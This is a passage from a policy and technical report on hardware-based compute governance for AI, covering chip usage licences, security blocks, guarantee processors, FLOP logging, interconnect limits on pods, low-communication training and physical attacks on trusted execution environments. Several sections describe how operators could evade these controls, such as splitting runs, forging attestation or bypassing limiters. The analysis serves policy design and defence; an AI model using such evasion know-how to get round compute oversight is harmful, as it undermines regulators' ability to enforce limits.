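| Guarantee processor | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | Possibly, as an add-on | Two to four years as an add-on, if it fits existing systems easily |

#### Firmware licensing

Firmware licensing is the quickest and cheapest option. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. He expected it to be simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining because the firmware only has to switch the chip on or off, not detect what kind of job the chip is running.

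Petrie's basic version uses serial numbers instead of random ones. Each licence names a particular chip and has a number, and the chip accepts it only if the number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. The chip has to store the highest number in a way that its owner cannot reverse, for example by burning microscopic fuses. Petrie estimated that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years, and the authority could not withdraw its permission during that time. If a chip has too few fuses, it can instead generate a random number each time it starts, as in the cycle above.

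Another weakness of serial numbers is that an owner could save up licences issued in advance and keep running the chip after the authority stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes that the authority require attestation, a signed statement from the chip that it has used its old licences, before sending new ones.

The design is also vulnerable to a flaw in any firmware version the manufacturer has signed, because an owner who has not yet updated past that version can keep using it indefinitely. Ansari considers reusing existing counters and firmware the weakest of the three approaches against a determined owner, and suitable mainly for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

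#### Thousands of security blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, proposes a design meant to remove that single point of failure. Each security block has its own random-number generator, signature checker and allowance, and controls a small but necessary piece of the chip. One piece might do part of an addition, while another might direct packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. If a block's allowance runs out, its piece stops working and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

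Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks hold only a public key, so an attacker who examined one under a microscope would find no secret to copy.

The authority would have far more licences to sign. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, at two licences per block per day, would need about 23,000 signatures a second. A modest group of servers could produce them, but anyone who stole the private key could unlock every chip that used the matching public key. The manufacturer could not replace that public key because it would be built into the circuits. If the authority lost every copy of the private key, those chips would stop for good. The paper suggests using different keys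 for different batches of chips, keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

Some blocks could use other methods in case the cryptography has a flaw. In one variant that needs no cryptography, the manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block requests at random. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know about half of the bits. The paper estimates that forging a licence would then take about 33 million guesses, or roughly a year if the block accepted one guess a second.

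The blocks work well for switching a chip off but poorly for measuring a training run. A block that directs packets counts packets, so somebody would have to work out how that count relates to FLOP. The rule the blocks enforce is also fixed when the chip is made. Ansari adds that they are spread across the chip with no sealed boundary around them, which matters for the physical attacks described in a later section.

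#### A guarantee processor

A guarantee processor is a separate secure processor between the accelerator and everything connected to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the two in one enclosure. The guarantee processor could read the data and instructions passing in and out, record the work and block any job that broke a rule. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the guarantee processor's secret keys and could also permanently disable the accelerator.

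The chip's rules are software, so the authorities could lower a cap from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP by sending a signed update. An owner might choose not to install it, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes combining updates with usage licences. Each new licence would specify the oldest acceptable version of the rules, and a chip with an older version would stop.

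A separate processor also avoids a conflict with manufacturers over the accelerator's design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that making features on the accelerator itself more secure may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to resist. A small processor can be simpler, and its designers can publish the plans for rival governments to inspect without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

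Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Other companies can already substitute their own version of this part, as Amazon does. Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. A guarantee processor on the network card would have access to traffic between servers and could read the accelerator's memory, although they warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings.

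The guarantee processor has to encrypt data so that nobody can change it on the way to another chip. By their estimate, encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own, and encrypting what it sends over the slower connection to the wider network would take 0.5 per cent. They aim to add no more than 1 or 2 per cent to costs in ordinary use, and perhaps 5 per cent where regulation requires it. Ansari says it is an open question how much performance would be lost by passing all data through one processor, and these rough figures for encryption do not settle it. He also notes that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, which the security blocks were meant to avoid.

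Supporters of this approach have lowered their expectations. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a check that even highly sophisticated tampering could not bypass without making the chip permanently useless. In the original vision, chips would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves and report nothing. Petrie and colleagues concluded a year later that early versions probably could not do this. A chip cannot detect what its user intends to do with a result, and nobody should trust a new kind of seal until it has had years of use. They therefore expect inspectors to visit, and inspectors need a list of the chips' owners and locations.

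### From one chip's count to one model's total

A training cap applies to a model, but a chip counts only its own work. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s. Each chip does 10^21 FLOP, which takes about a month. A chip that spent the same month answering chatbot questions could have the same count.

If the counts from all the chips in a data centre add up to less than the cap, no run there can have exceeded it. This check works for small sites, but a large, busy one soon passes the cap through ordinary work. Its owner could then claim that 80 per cent of the computing went to inference when all of it went into one training run, or present the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs.

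The count has to travel with the data to give a total for the model. In a scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, each guarantee processor would keep a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work may have influenced the data it holds. When a chip sends results to another, its guarantee processor attaches the log. The receiving processor adds entries for any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher figure for any chip that appears in both.

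Logging each chip's work separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a running total, A would receive a result marked 3,000, add its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000.

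The log for a cluster of a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. It would burden shorter messages, so they suggest that some chips could summarise the figures for a group.

The log would miss earlier computation if its results were loaded as ordinary data. A developer could stop a run just below the cap, save the half-trained model and load it into a "new" run as if it were training data. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. An auditor could inspect outside data and sign its fingerprint, and the guarantee processor would accept only data with a signed fingerprint. Alternatively, the system could delay the reuse of results. If each run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and its results could not enter another run for three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about two and a half years.

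Some loopholes would remain. If a chip generates thousands of practice answers and passes on only the best, the work behind the rejected ones may not appear in the log. A developer could also train several models separately, each within the cap, and combine them afterwards on other hardware. Petrie and colleagues think combining models this way is somewhat unlikely to gain more than a tenfold increase in training compute would. A regulator worried about this could set the cap ten times lower, but that would also ban many runs that were not part of such a scheme.

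#### Proving what a run did

Regulators could get similar evidence without a guarantee processor if developers kept records that somebody else could check. Ansari traces this approach to proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and notes which data it used in between. A checker then picks a few intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and compares the results. Shavit's inspection scheme also had the chips save fingerprints, so that the developer could not invent the records later.

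The checker needs the developer's data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in principle keep them secret, but Shavit found such proofs too inefficient for training runs. He suggested doing the checking on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Ansari judges that proof of training still needs research, since nobody has shown that the protocols are both efficient and secure against cheating.

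Attestation can make the records harder to fake. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot interfere with, can sign a record of the software and data a chip loaded. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing such products in 2025. The signature shows that a particular program ran, but the developer can still run a different program without a signature. According to the 2025 accounts that Ansari cites, Nvidia's version did not yet work for jobs spread over several accelerators, although the company had suggested that its next generation would support them.

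A regulator could also test the chips from outside. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, combined four kinds of task, including matrix multiplication and a test of whether data is in the accelerator's own memory. How quickly the chip returns results gives clues about how it is working. They present these tests as a complement to other evidence, and the tests do not measure a single model's total FLOP.

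A developer would have to account for all of its computing to show that no forbidden run took place. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. The developer would produce signed records for every job and for idle time, and the records would have to add up to the total capacity of its chips. For example, 100,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at their rated speed. A large gap between the records and that capacity could hide a training run. The method works only if the regulator knows about all of the developer's chips.

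### How ready is the technology?

Chip companies have sold processors with features that customers must pay to unlock. CNAS noted in 2024 that some commercial hardware already needed an operating licence, and RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand. Under that programme, Intel sold some Xeon server processors with certain features switched off, and customers could pay once to unlock them or pay according to use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Tom's Hardware took this as a sign that Intel had abandoned the programme. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought.

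Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with working licences. It is weaker evidence that the licences are secure, since a customer who broke the lock would have gained only a few extra features. By breaking a compute cap, a data centre's owner could gain a model that competitors are forbidden to build.

Ansari says hardware off-switches, like on-chip metering and proof of training, still need research and development. Licensing built on chips' existing security features is closer to ready and mainly needs engineering work. But he thinks it would need more research before it could resist a government with physical access to the chips. For now he recommends using existing counters for domestic rules and developing sealed guarantee processors for international agreements.

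His statement that on-chip mechanisms lack functional prototypes comes from earlier work, and researchers have built or tested some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee processor that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, so they could help check the chip's own counters. A device that measures power would still need much more development before it could total a model's FLOP across thousands of chips and stop the run.

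CNAS estimates that development alone would take 18 months to four years. Ansari cites a further four years before secure versions made up enough of the world's chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A programme that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a guarantee processor built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to phase in. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. The estimate for older chips assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has recently. If growth slows, old chips will remain useful for longer.

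Their estimate also depends on the level of the cap. Chips too old for the largest runs can still do smaller ones, and 1,000 H100s can reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Under a cap that low, unlocked chips would remain a problem long after leading developers had replaced theirs.

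## How could hardware limit the size of a cluster or the speed of a model?

If a regulator cannot reliably measure how much computation a chip performs, it could instead limit the chip's connections to other chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together. If each chip can exchange data quickly with only a small group of others, the owner cannot easily combine them for such a run, however many they have. Restricting groups of chips could also cap how fast a finished model runs, although that is harder.

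### Why training needs fast links

To train quickly, a developer gives copies of the same model to many groups of chips. Each group processes its own batch of text and computes a gradient, a small correction for every weight in the model. Before starting the next batch, the groups average their gradients and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. This exchange involves one number for each weight at every step.

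*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, during training. At two bytes per number, each copy sends about 1.34 terabytes at every step and receives as much back. If a step takes ten seconds, the links must carry about 134 gigabytes a second in each direction. Copies answering users don't need to exchange anything with each other. A group of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second, roughly a hundred-thousandth as much.

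They also measured the traffic between two servers with two A100 chips each. Training small language models produced an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, while answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation produced the most traffic of the inference tasks, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would keep a training run from finishing in a reasonable time. A frontier cluster has far more than four chips, but larger models also have more gradients to exchange, so the gap between training and inference traffic is unlikely to close as models grow.

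The limit also slowed legitimate use, because an operator has to load a model before running it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so loading it at 1 megabyte a second would take 39 hours. A regulator would probably have to allow faster loading, and then check that nobody was using the exception to pass training results between groups.

### Locking chips into groups

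RAND's 2024 report proposed a "Fixed Set", a pod of chips that communicate with one another at full speed but with anything outside only slowly. One suggested figure for communication outside the pod is less than 1 gigabyte a second, which Ansari traces to a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency. Aguirre's version gives each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to.

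*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed pod of chips that would be permitted to connect only with one another. The chips would check for altered firmware or extra chips in the pod, and stop working if they found either. But chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a fixed pod would make it awkward to replace them.

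One proposed alternative is an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data. It could connect to only a set number of chips, and only the regulator or another trusted body could change that number. A regulator could allow one company 10,000 connected chips and another 100 without requiring different hardware from the manufacturer.

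A chip or network switch can detect only the devices directly connected to it, so neither can easily determine the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and issuing the keys only for permitted connections. The H100 can already encrypt traffic to and from the server's main processor, but encrypting its fastest links to other chips would probably require additional circuits.

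An owner may be able to join two pods despite link limits by breaking the locks on only a few chips, because those chips could carry the averaged gradients from one pod to the other. Usage licences don't have this weakness, since an owner has to break 10,000 locks to run 10,000 chips without licences. An owner could also avoid the restricted links by routing data through the servers' main processors, though training would then be slower.

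In April 2026, Ansari rated restrictions built into chips as speculative, but thought that limits in network equipment needed only engineering work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that a group called Amodo has since built a prototype that uses separate network processors to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. The first hardware limits would therefore probably be in the data centre's network, where inspectors would have to watch for undeclared cables and wireless links.

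### The A800 and H800

The United States has already tried a loose limit on the links between chips. Under the export rules of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for sale to China only if it exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. The new chips were as fast as the originals at the arithmetic used in AI.

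The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. According to its technical report, the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and uses 37 billion weights for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times MIRI's proposed limit. The engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication and arranged the work so that data moved while the other units were computing.

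In October 2023, BIS stopped using link speed to identify restricted chips. It kept the threshold for computing speed and added one for performance density, a chip's computing speed relative to its area.

DeepSeek's success shows that good engineers can work around a halving of link speed. It is weaker evidence that they could work around a pod limit. The H800's limit was 400 times the 1 gigabyte a second that BIS had asked about, and it didn't cap how many chips could work together. It also applied to the links inside each server, whereas a pod limit would restrict the links between servers, which ran at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip in DeepSeek's cluster.

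### Training with little communication

The main objection to link limits is that developers are learning to train with far less communication. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Several groups of chips start with identical copies of a model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for, say, 500 steps, using its own share of the data.
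3. Each group subtracts the weights it started with from the weights it has now. The difference records everything its copy has learned in those steps.
4. The groups average these differences and use the result to update the original weights.
5. Every group begins again from the updated model.

One exchange replaces 500. The groups can reduce the traffic further by rounding each number to one byte or less.

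Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this against their own limit with a model of 8 billion weights. Traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But a single exchange for a model of that size is about 16 gigabytes, which takes more than four hours to send at 1 megabyte a second. They concluded that the limit withstood the attempt.

A looser limit might not. The table below applies their traffic estimate for DeepSeek-R1 to three limits on each pod. It assumes ten-second steps, two bytes per weight, chips that keep computing while they communicate, and a model that learns as well from rare exchanges as from frequent ones. The middle limit comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for 72-chip pods by Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology.

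| Limit outside the pod | Time for one exchange | Ordinary training | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 22 minutes | 134 times slower | No slower |
| 125 megabytes a second | 3 hours | About 1,100 times slower | About twice as slow |
| 1 megabyte a second | 15.5 days | About 134,000 times slower | About 270 times slower |

A limit of 1 gigabyte a second would therefore stop ordinary training across pods but leave DiLoCo unaffected. At 125 megabytes a second, rounding the numbers to one byte would remove nearly all of the remaining delay. The lowest limit works against both methods but might be too low for a busy pod. Lucid Computing calculated that a pod reading large numbers of images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes a second, and chose a limit at least twice as high so that honest operators would not notice it.

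#### The largest runs so far

Developers who train over the internet have worked at a much smaller scale than the frontier companies. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect finished in late 2024, has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. According to Lucid Computing, the training run cut communication between groups about 400-fold. In April 2026, Ansari still gave 10 billion weights as the largest size for startups training across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

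A larger run had appeared the month before. Covenant-72B, from a project called Templar, has 72 billion weights and was trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 sixteen months earlier. Training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so it would have risen by a similar factor in that time. Judging by these two runs, internet training is keeping pace with the frontier but not catching up.

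Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation in the largest runs of 2025, without any of the fast links between sites that a regulator would restrict. Training of this kind is still far from a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it is already close to MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, since the run reached almost half that limit.

#### Models too large for a pod

Lucid Computing proposes to counter DiLoCo by keeping pods small. DiLoCo requires each group of chips to hold a complete copy of the model, along with the extra data that training needs. Lucid's pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to run a model of 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable. Training a model ten times larger would take at least 480 terabytes, or the memory of about 36 pods. If the operator also used the pods' slower memory, Lucid estimates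 that the minimum would fall to 16 pods.

The operator would then have to split the model into 16 stages and pass every token's intermediate results from pod to pod. Each token crosses 15 boundaries going forward and 15 going back, at about 32 kilobytes per crossing, which adds up to nearly 1 megabyte of traffic. With a link of 125 megabytes per second, a pod that could otherwise process 12,000 tokens per second would process about 127.

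Lucid then adds a router that sends each incoming request to a pod at random. Any pod can answer a user, but training data has to reach a pod holding the right stage. Only one pod in 16 would hold it, so on average the operator would have to send everything 16 times. That cuts the training rate to about eight tokens a second, or 1,500 times slower than normal. If the operator could compress the data fourfold, the run would still be nearly 400 times slower than normal.

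Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced these calculations for Lucid, which had not yet built the system or invited anyone to attack it. They also depend on who arranges the pods, because an operator who could put 100 pods holding the same stage behind one router would defeat the random routing. With compression, the slowdown could then fall to about 25-fold. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors regularly reassign pods to routers at random.

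The design has drawbacks for honest companies. A pod could only answer requests, so an AI agent would have to run its web searches and programs on other machines. Because requests are routed randomly, a pod may not have received the earlier part of a conversation, so the user's software has to send the whole text again with each message.

Most of these obstacles don't apply to a model that fits inside one pod. By Lucid's figures, a single pod does about 2.9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, so without any outside communication it would take 110 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only 40 days to reach 10^24. Pods of this size could help to enforce Aguirre's limit but not MIRI's, which is why MIRI's treaty allows so few chips outside monitored sites.

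#### Is AI computing different from other computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) that what people call AI grew out of the existing combination of computers, networks, data and software, and is not a separate technology with its own controls. Governing AI as such would then mean controlling that whole system, which would heavily burden everyone who uses it.

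Supporters of hardware limits reply that they need to control only a small part of all computing hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. The traffic measurements also suggest that large-scale training is unusual even among uses of those chips. Mueller's objection is therefore weak against a limit on the very largest clusters. It becomes stronger as the limit falls, because a run like Covenant-72B uses the same internet connections as everybody else, and a regulator who tried to stop it by restricting those connections would restrict other users too.

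### Speed limits for finished models

Hardware could enforce a cap on inference, such as Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s, by limiting the size of the group of chips that runs the system or by slowing each chip.

A pod naturally limits how fast one copy of a model can run. The chips that hold the copy's parts need fast links between them, so the copy cannot easily spread beyond the pod to gain speed. Lucid's pod is rated at about 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, less than a hundredth of Aguirre's limit.

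A limit on link speed tight enough to stop training would barely hinder a team of AI agents, because the agents can communicate in text. At two bytes per token, a link of 1 megabyte a second carries 500,000 tokens a second. Ten thousand agents sharing that link could each send 50 tokens a second, far faster than a person types. Agents that use one another's results would still count as one system under Aguirre's definition.

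Slowing the chips has a similar gap. Ma and Forzani simulated two ways to slow a model through a chip's cache. Shrinking the cache slows the reading of prompts, and delaying its replies slows the writing of answers. In the simulations, each method cut performance by up to 80 per cent.

They also tried slowing the clock of the network that moves data around the chip. Running it at an eighth of its normal rate made prompts take nearly eight times as long to read and answers more than twice as long to write. This was the most powerful single control for reading prompts, but they left it out of their final design because it affects every kind of work. The cache controls mostly did not affect the six non-AI programs they tested, which matters if the same chips also run scientific simulations.

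Which control works depends on how many requests a chip processes at once, called the batch size. Delaying the cache was effective at a batch size of 128, but somewhere between 512 and 1,024 the chip's work began to resemble reading a prompt, and the other controls became the effective ones. An operator limited only by the delay could therefore recover some of the lost output by answering more users at once.

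Even under a complete set of controls, an operator could still serve the same number of users or run the same number of agents by adding chips, just as a developer could add chips to compensate for a throttled training run. The cost of the extra hardware and electricity may deter the operator, but adding chips would remain technically possible.

Extra chips help a single conversation less. A language model generates one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it, so a second copy of the model cannot generate the next paragraph while the first is working on this one. The operator could divide one copy among more chips, but that needs fast links between them. Throttling and small pods would therefore limit the speed of one copy better together than separately. Limiting how many copies work on the same problem would require records of what the copies were doing.

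### Telling training from inference

A cap that treats training and inference differently requires a way to tell which one a chip is running. The simplest evidence is traffic between groups of chips, as in the experiments above. Cloud companies can also look at power use, memory traffic and how busy the chips are. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a frontier training run stands out because it keeps many accelerators working steadily near their peak and communicating in regular patterns.

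Ansari reports that software using such measurements has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The software was distinguishing training from other kinds of computing, such as scientific work, which is easier than distinguishing it from AI inference. The result also applies to cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it, for example by adding meaningless calculations or dividing a run among several cloud companies.

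Software that detects AI training with 95 per cent accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when training is rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of them AI training, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 of the others. Those flags are useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but chips that shut down automatically on the same evidence would halt 49 unrelated jobs in order to stop 19 training jobs.

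Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Generating the answers can take most of the computation, and the chips run the same operations as in ordinary inference. A developer could generate the answers on thousands of pods that appear to be serving customers, send them out as text, and adjust the weights on a much smaller cluster elsewhere.

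Prime Intellect openly did something similar in 2025 when it trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on computers scattered around the world. Most of the computers only generated answers, so they needed to exchange little beyond that text and an occasional new copy of the model.

A link limit can still slow this process only by delaying those new copies. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about an hour and a half to reach a pod at 125 megabytes a second, and nearly eight days at 1 megabyte a second. The pods would work from old versions of the model for most of the run at the slower speed, but a developer could update them many times a day at the faster one. Lucid Computing says its design does not cover reinforcement learning or fine-tuning within a single pod.

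## Could the owner of a chip disable its limits?

Usage licences, link limits and signed records all depend on equipment that belongs to the party they restrain. The owner can open the case and attach instruments without having to break in over a network or get past a guard, and can try again on another chip if an attempt destroys one.

Chip makers did not design today's protections to resist an owner capable of sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia's data-centre chips offer confidential computing, a feature that provides a trusted execution environment. It lets a bank, for example, process its records on rented machines without the cloud company reading them. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, says Nvidia meant the feature to withstand "basic physical attacks" on the H100 but explicitly excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". The machine's operator also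 decides whether to switch the feature on. According to Ansari, RAND's 2024 report found that the H100's security features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

### Three kinds of adversary

Ansari argues that whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on who is attacking it. He distinguishes between attacks by companies, well-funded private groups and states.

He expects companies to attack mainly the software. A company that wanted to avoid a licence fee or a reporting duty might alter the firmware on a chip that checks signatures poorly, exploit a mistake in the licence check, or rearrange its work so that monitoring software misclassifies it. Signed firmware and a strictly enforced chain of trust should be an adequate defence, and the H100 already has both in some form.

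Private groups in countries with weak enforcement could also physically attack selected chips. With equipment that anyone can buy, they could try to deduce a secret key from variations in a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage so that the licence check gives the wrong result. Chips can include circuits that resist these attacks, as smartcards do, but the circuits take up space. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors in each of Petrie's security blocks leave enough room for them. A guarantee processor is easier to protect because designers can concentrate the defences around one enclosure.

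States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits. Ansari doesn't expect any chip to withstand this, and thinks it is enough for the attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find. He worries more that a state could interfere with a chip's design or manufacture, giving a whole production run a hidden weakness.

This scheme probably understates what companies can do. The ones that a compute cap would restrict most are very rich, and several design their own chips, so their technical abilities may be closer to a state's than to an ordinary firm's. The law is their main constraint, since an employee could report the tampering and a court could seize the company's assets. That constraint would not apply to a company in a country that ignored the cap. Physical attacks have also proved cheap enough for hobbyists.

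### The attacks on attestation

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the trusted execution environments in server processors. All three used a device connected between a processor and its memory. The first two affected older Intel servers, while TEE.fail also worked on current ones from Intel and AMD.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost under $1,000, roughly 3 per cent of the price of one H100. Equipment in earlier research cost about $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer who works on such systems, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, which an owner already has.

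The researchers extracted an Intel processor's attestation key from a machine with all its security updates installed. They could use the key to sign false statements about what a machine was running, and Intel's standard check accepted them. This one key let them forge a statement for any processor.

The attack also affected Nvidia's attestation, because the H100's confidential computing relies on the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed the Nvidia check while running with no protection. The researchers did not have to extract a key from the Nvidia chip, because they forged only the link between the attestation and their machine.

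One of Nvidia's aims for the H100 was to stop devices on the memory connections from leaking data, but the memory in this attack belongs to the main processor, whose makers promise no such protection. Intel repeated in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD took the same position. Intel also indicated to the researchers that a software update could not fix the memory encryption, so the affected processors will remain vulnerable.

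Such an attack threatens reporting more than licensing. An owner could use it to show a regulator signed records of harmless work while the chips did something else. It would not by itself extend a usage licence, because the accelerator checks the licence with its own circuits.

Chuang and colleagues report that several services that rely on trusted execution environments have responded by starting to accept only machines known to be in secure buildings. Intel has published a standard that would let a data centre's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. This helps a customer who trusts a large cloud company more than a stranger, but not a regulator enforcing a compute cap, because the operator is the one the regulator suspects. Someone else, such as a resident inspector, would have to vouch for the machine.

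#### Results from 2026

Nvidia's newer chips no longer have the restriction Ansari reported, which limited protection to a single accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which several accelerators encrypt the links between them. But the remote check still combines a report from the accelerators with one from an Intel processor, and TEE.fail showed how to forge the Intel report.

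Other attacks published in 2026 came from users of a shared machine rather than its owner. One, GPUBreach, corrupts a graphics card's memory using software alone. ThaiCERT warned in *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) that an attacker could use it to take control of the whole computer. In tests described in *GPUBreach* (2026), the attack recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. *PAGE404* (2026) found that users sharing one of Nvidia's Grace Hopper data-centre chips were not fully isolated from each other. The paper's reviewers believed it was the first security analysis of that chip but wanted to see more damaging attacks.

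None of these results shows an owner removing a limit, but they suggest that researchers have only begun to examine the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for a compute cap is a limit Nvidia put on its gaming cards. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, hoping miners would leave the cards for gamers. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing", and that the chip, its start-up firmware and the driver (the software that controls the card) all had to authenticate one another.

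The following month, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver with an incomplete limiter. The cards accepted it because it had Nvidia's genuine signature (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but it had no expiry date and people could keep sharing copies. The release did less damage than it might have because the driver was for Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux.

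Outsiders then defeated the limiter without Nvidia's help. In 2021 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored up to 70 per cent of a card's full mining speed, and by May 2022 it had restored full speed on most of the affected cards (Lal, 2022, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3000 series LHR mining limit gets fully bypassed*). NiceHash soon recovered 90 per cent on two later models with a revised limiter (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*). Outsiders had broken the original limiter in about 15 months, even though Smith estimated that an unlocked RTX 3060 earned its owner only about $5 a day.

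In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and threatened to publish what it had stolen unless the company removed the mining limits. According to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*, the leaked files included two certificates for signing Nvidia's software. Both had expired, but other criminals could still use them to make malicious programs look genuine.

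NiceHash's success is only moderate evidence against usage licences, because such licences don't have to detect what kind of work a chip is doing. The faulty driver is more worrying for firmware licensing, because one faulty version signed by the manufacturer could remove the limits on every chip that ran it. Petrie's security blocks don't use firmware, so they would avoid this problem.

### Does an attack have to be repeated on every chip?

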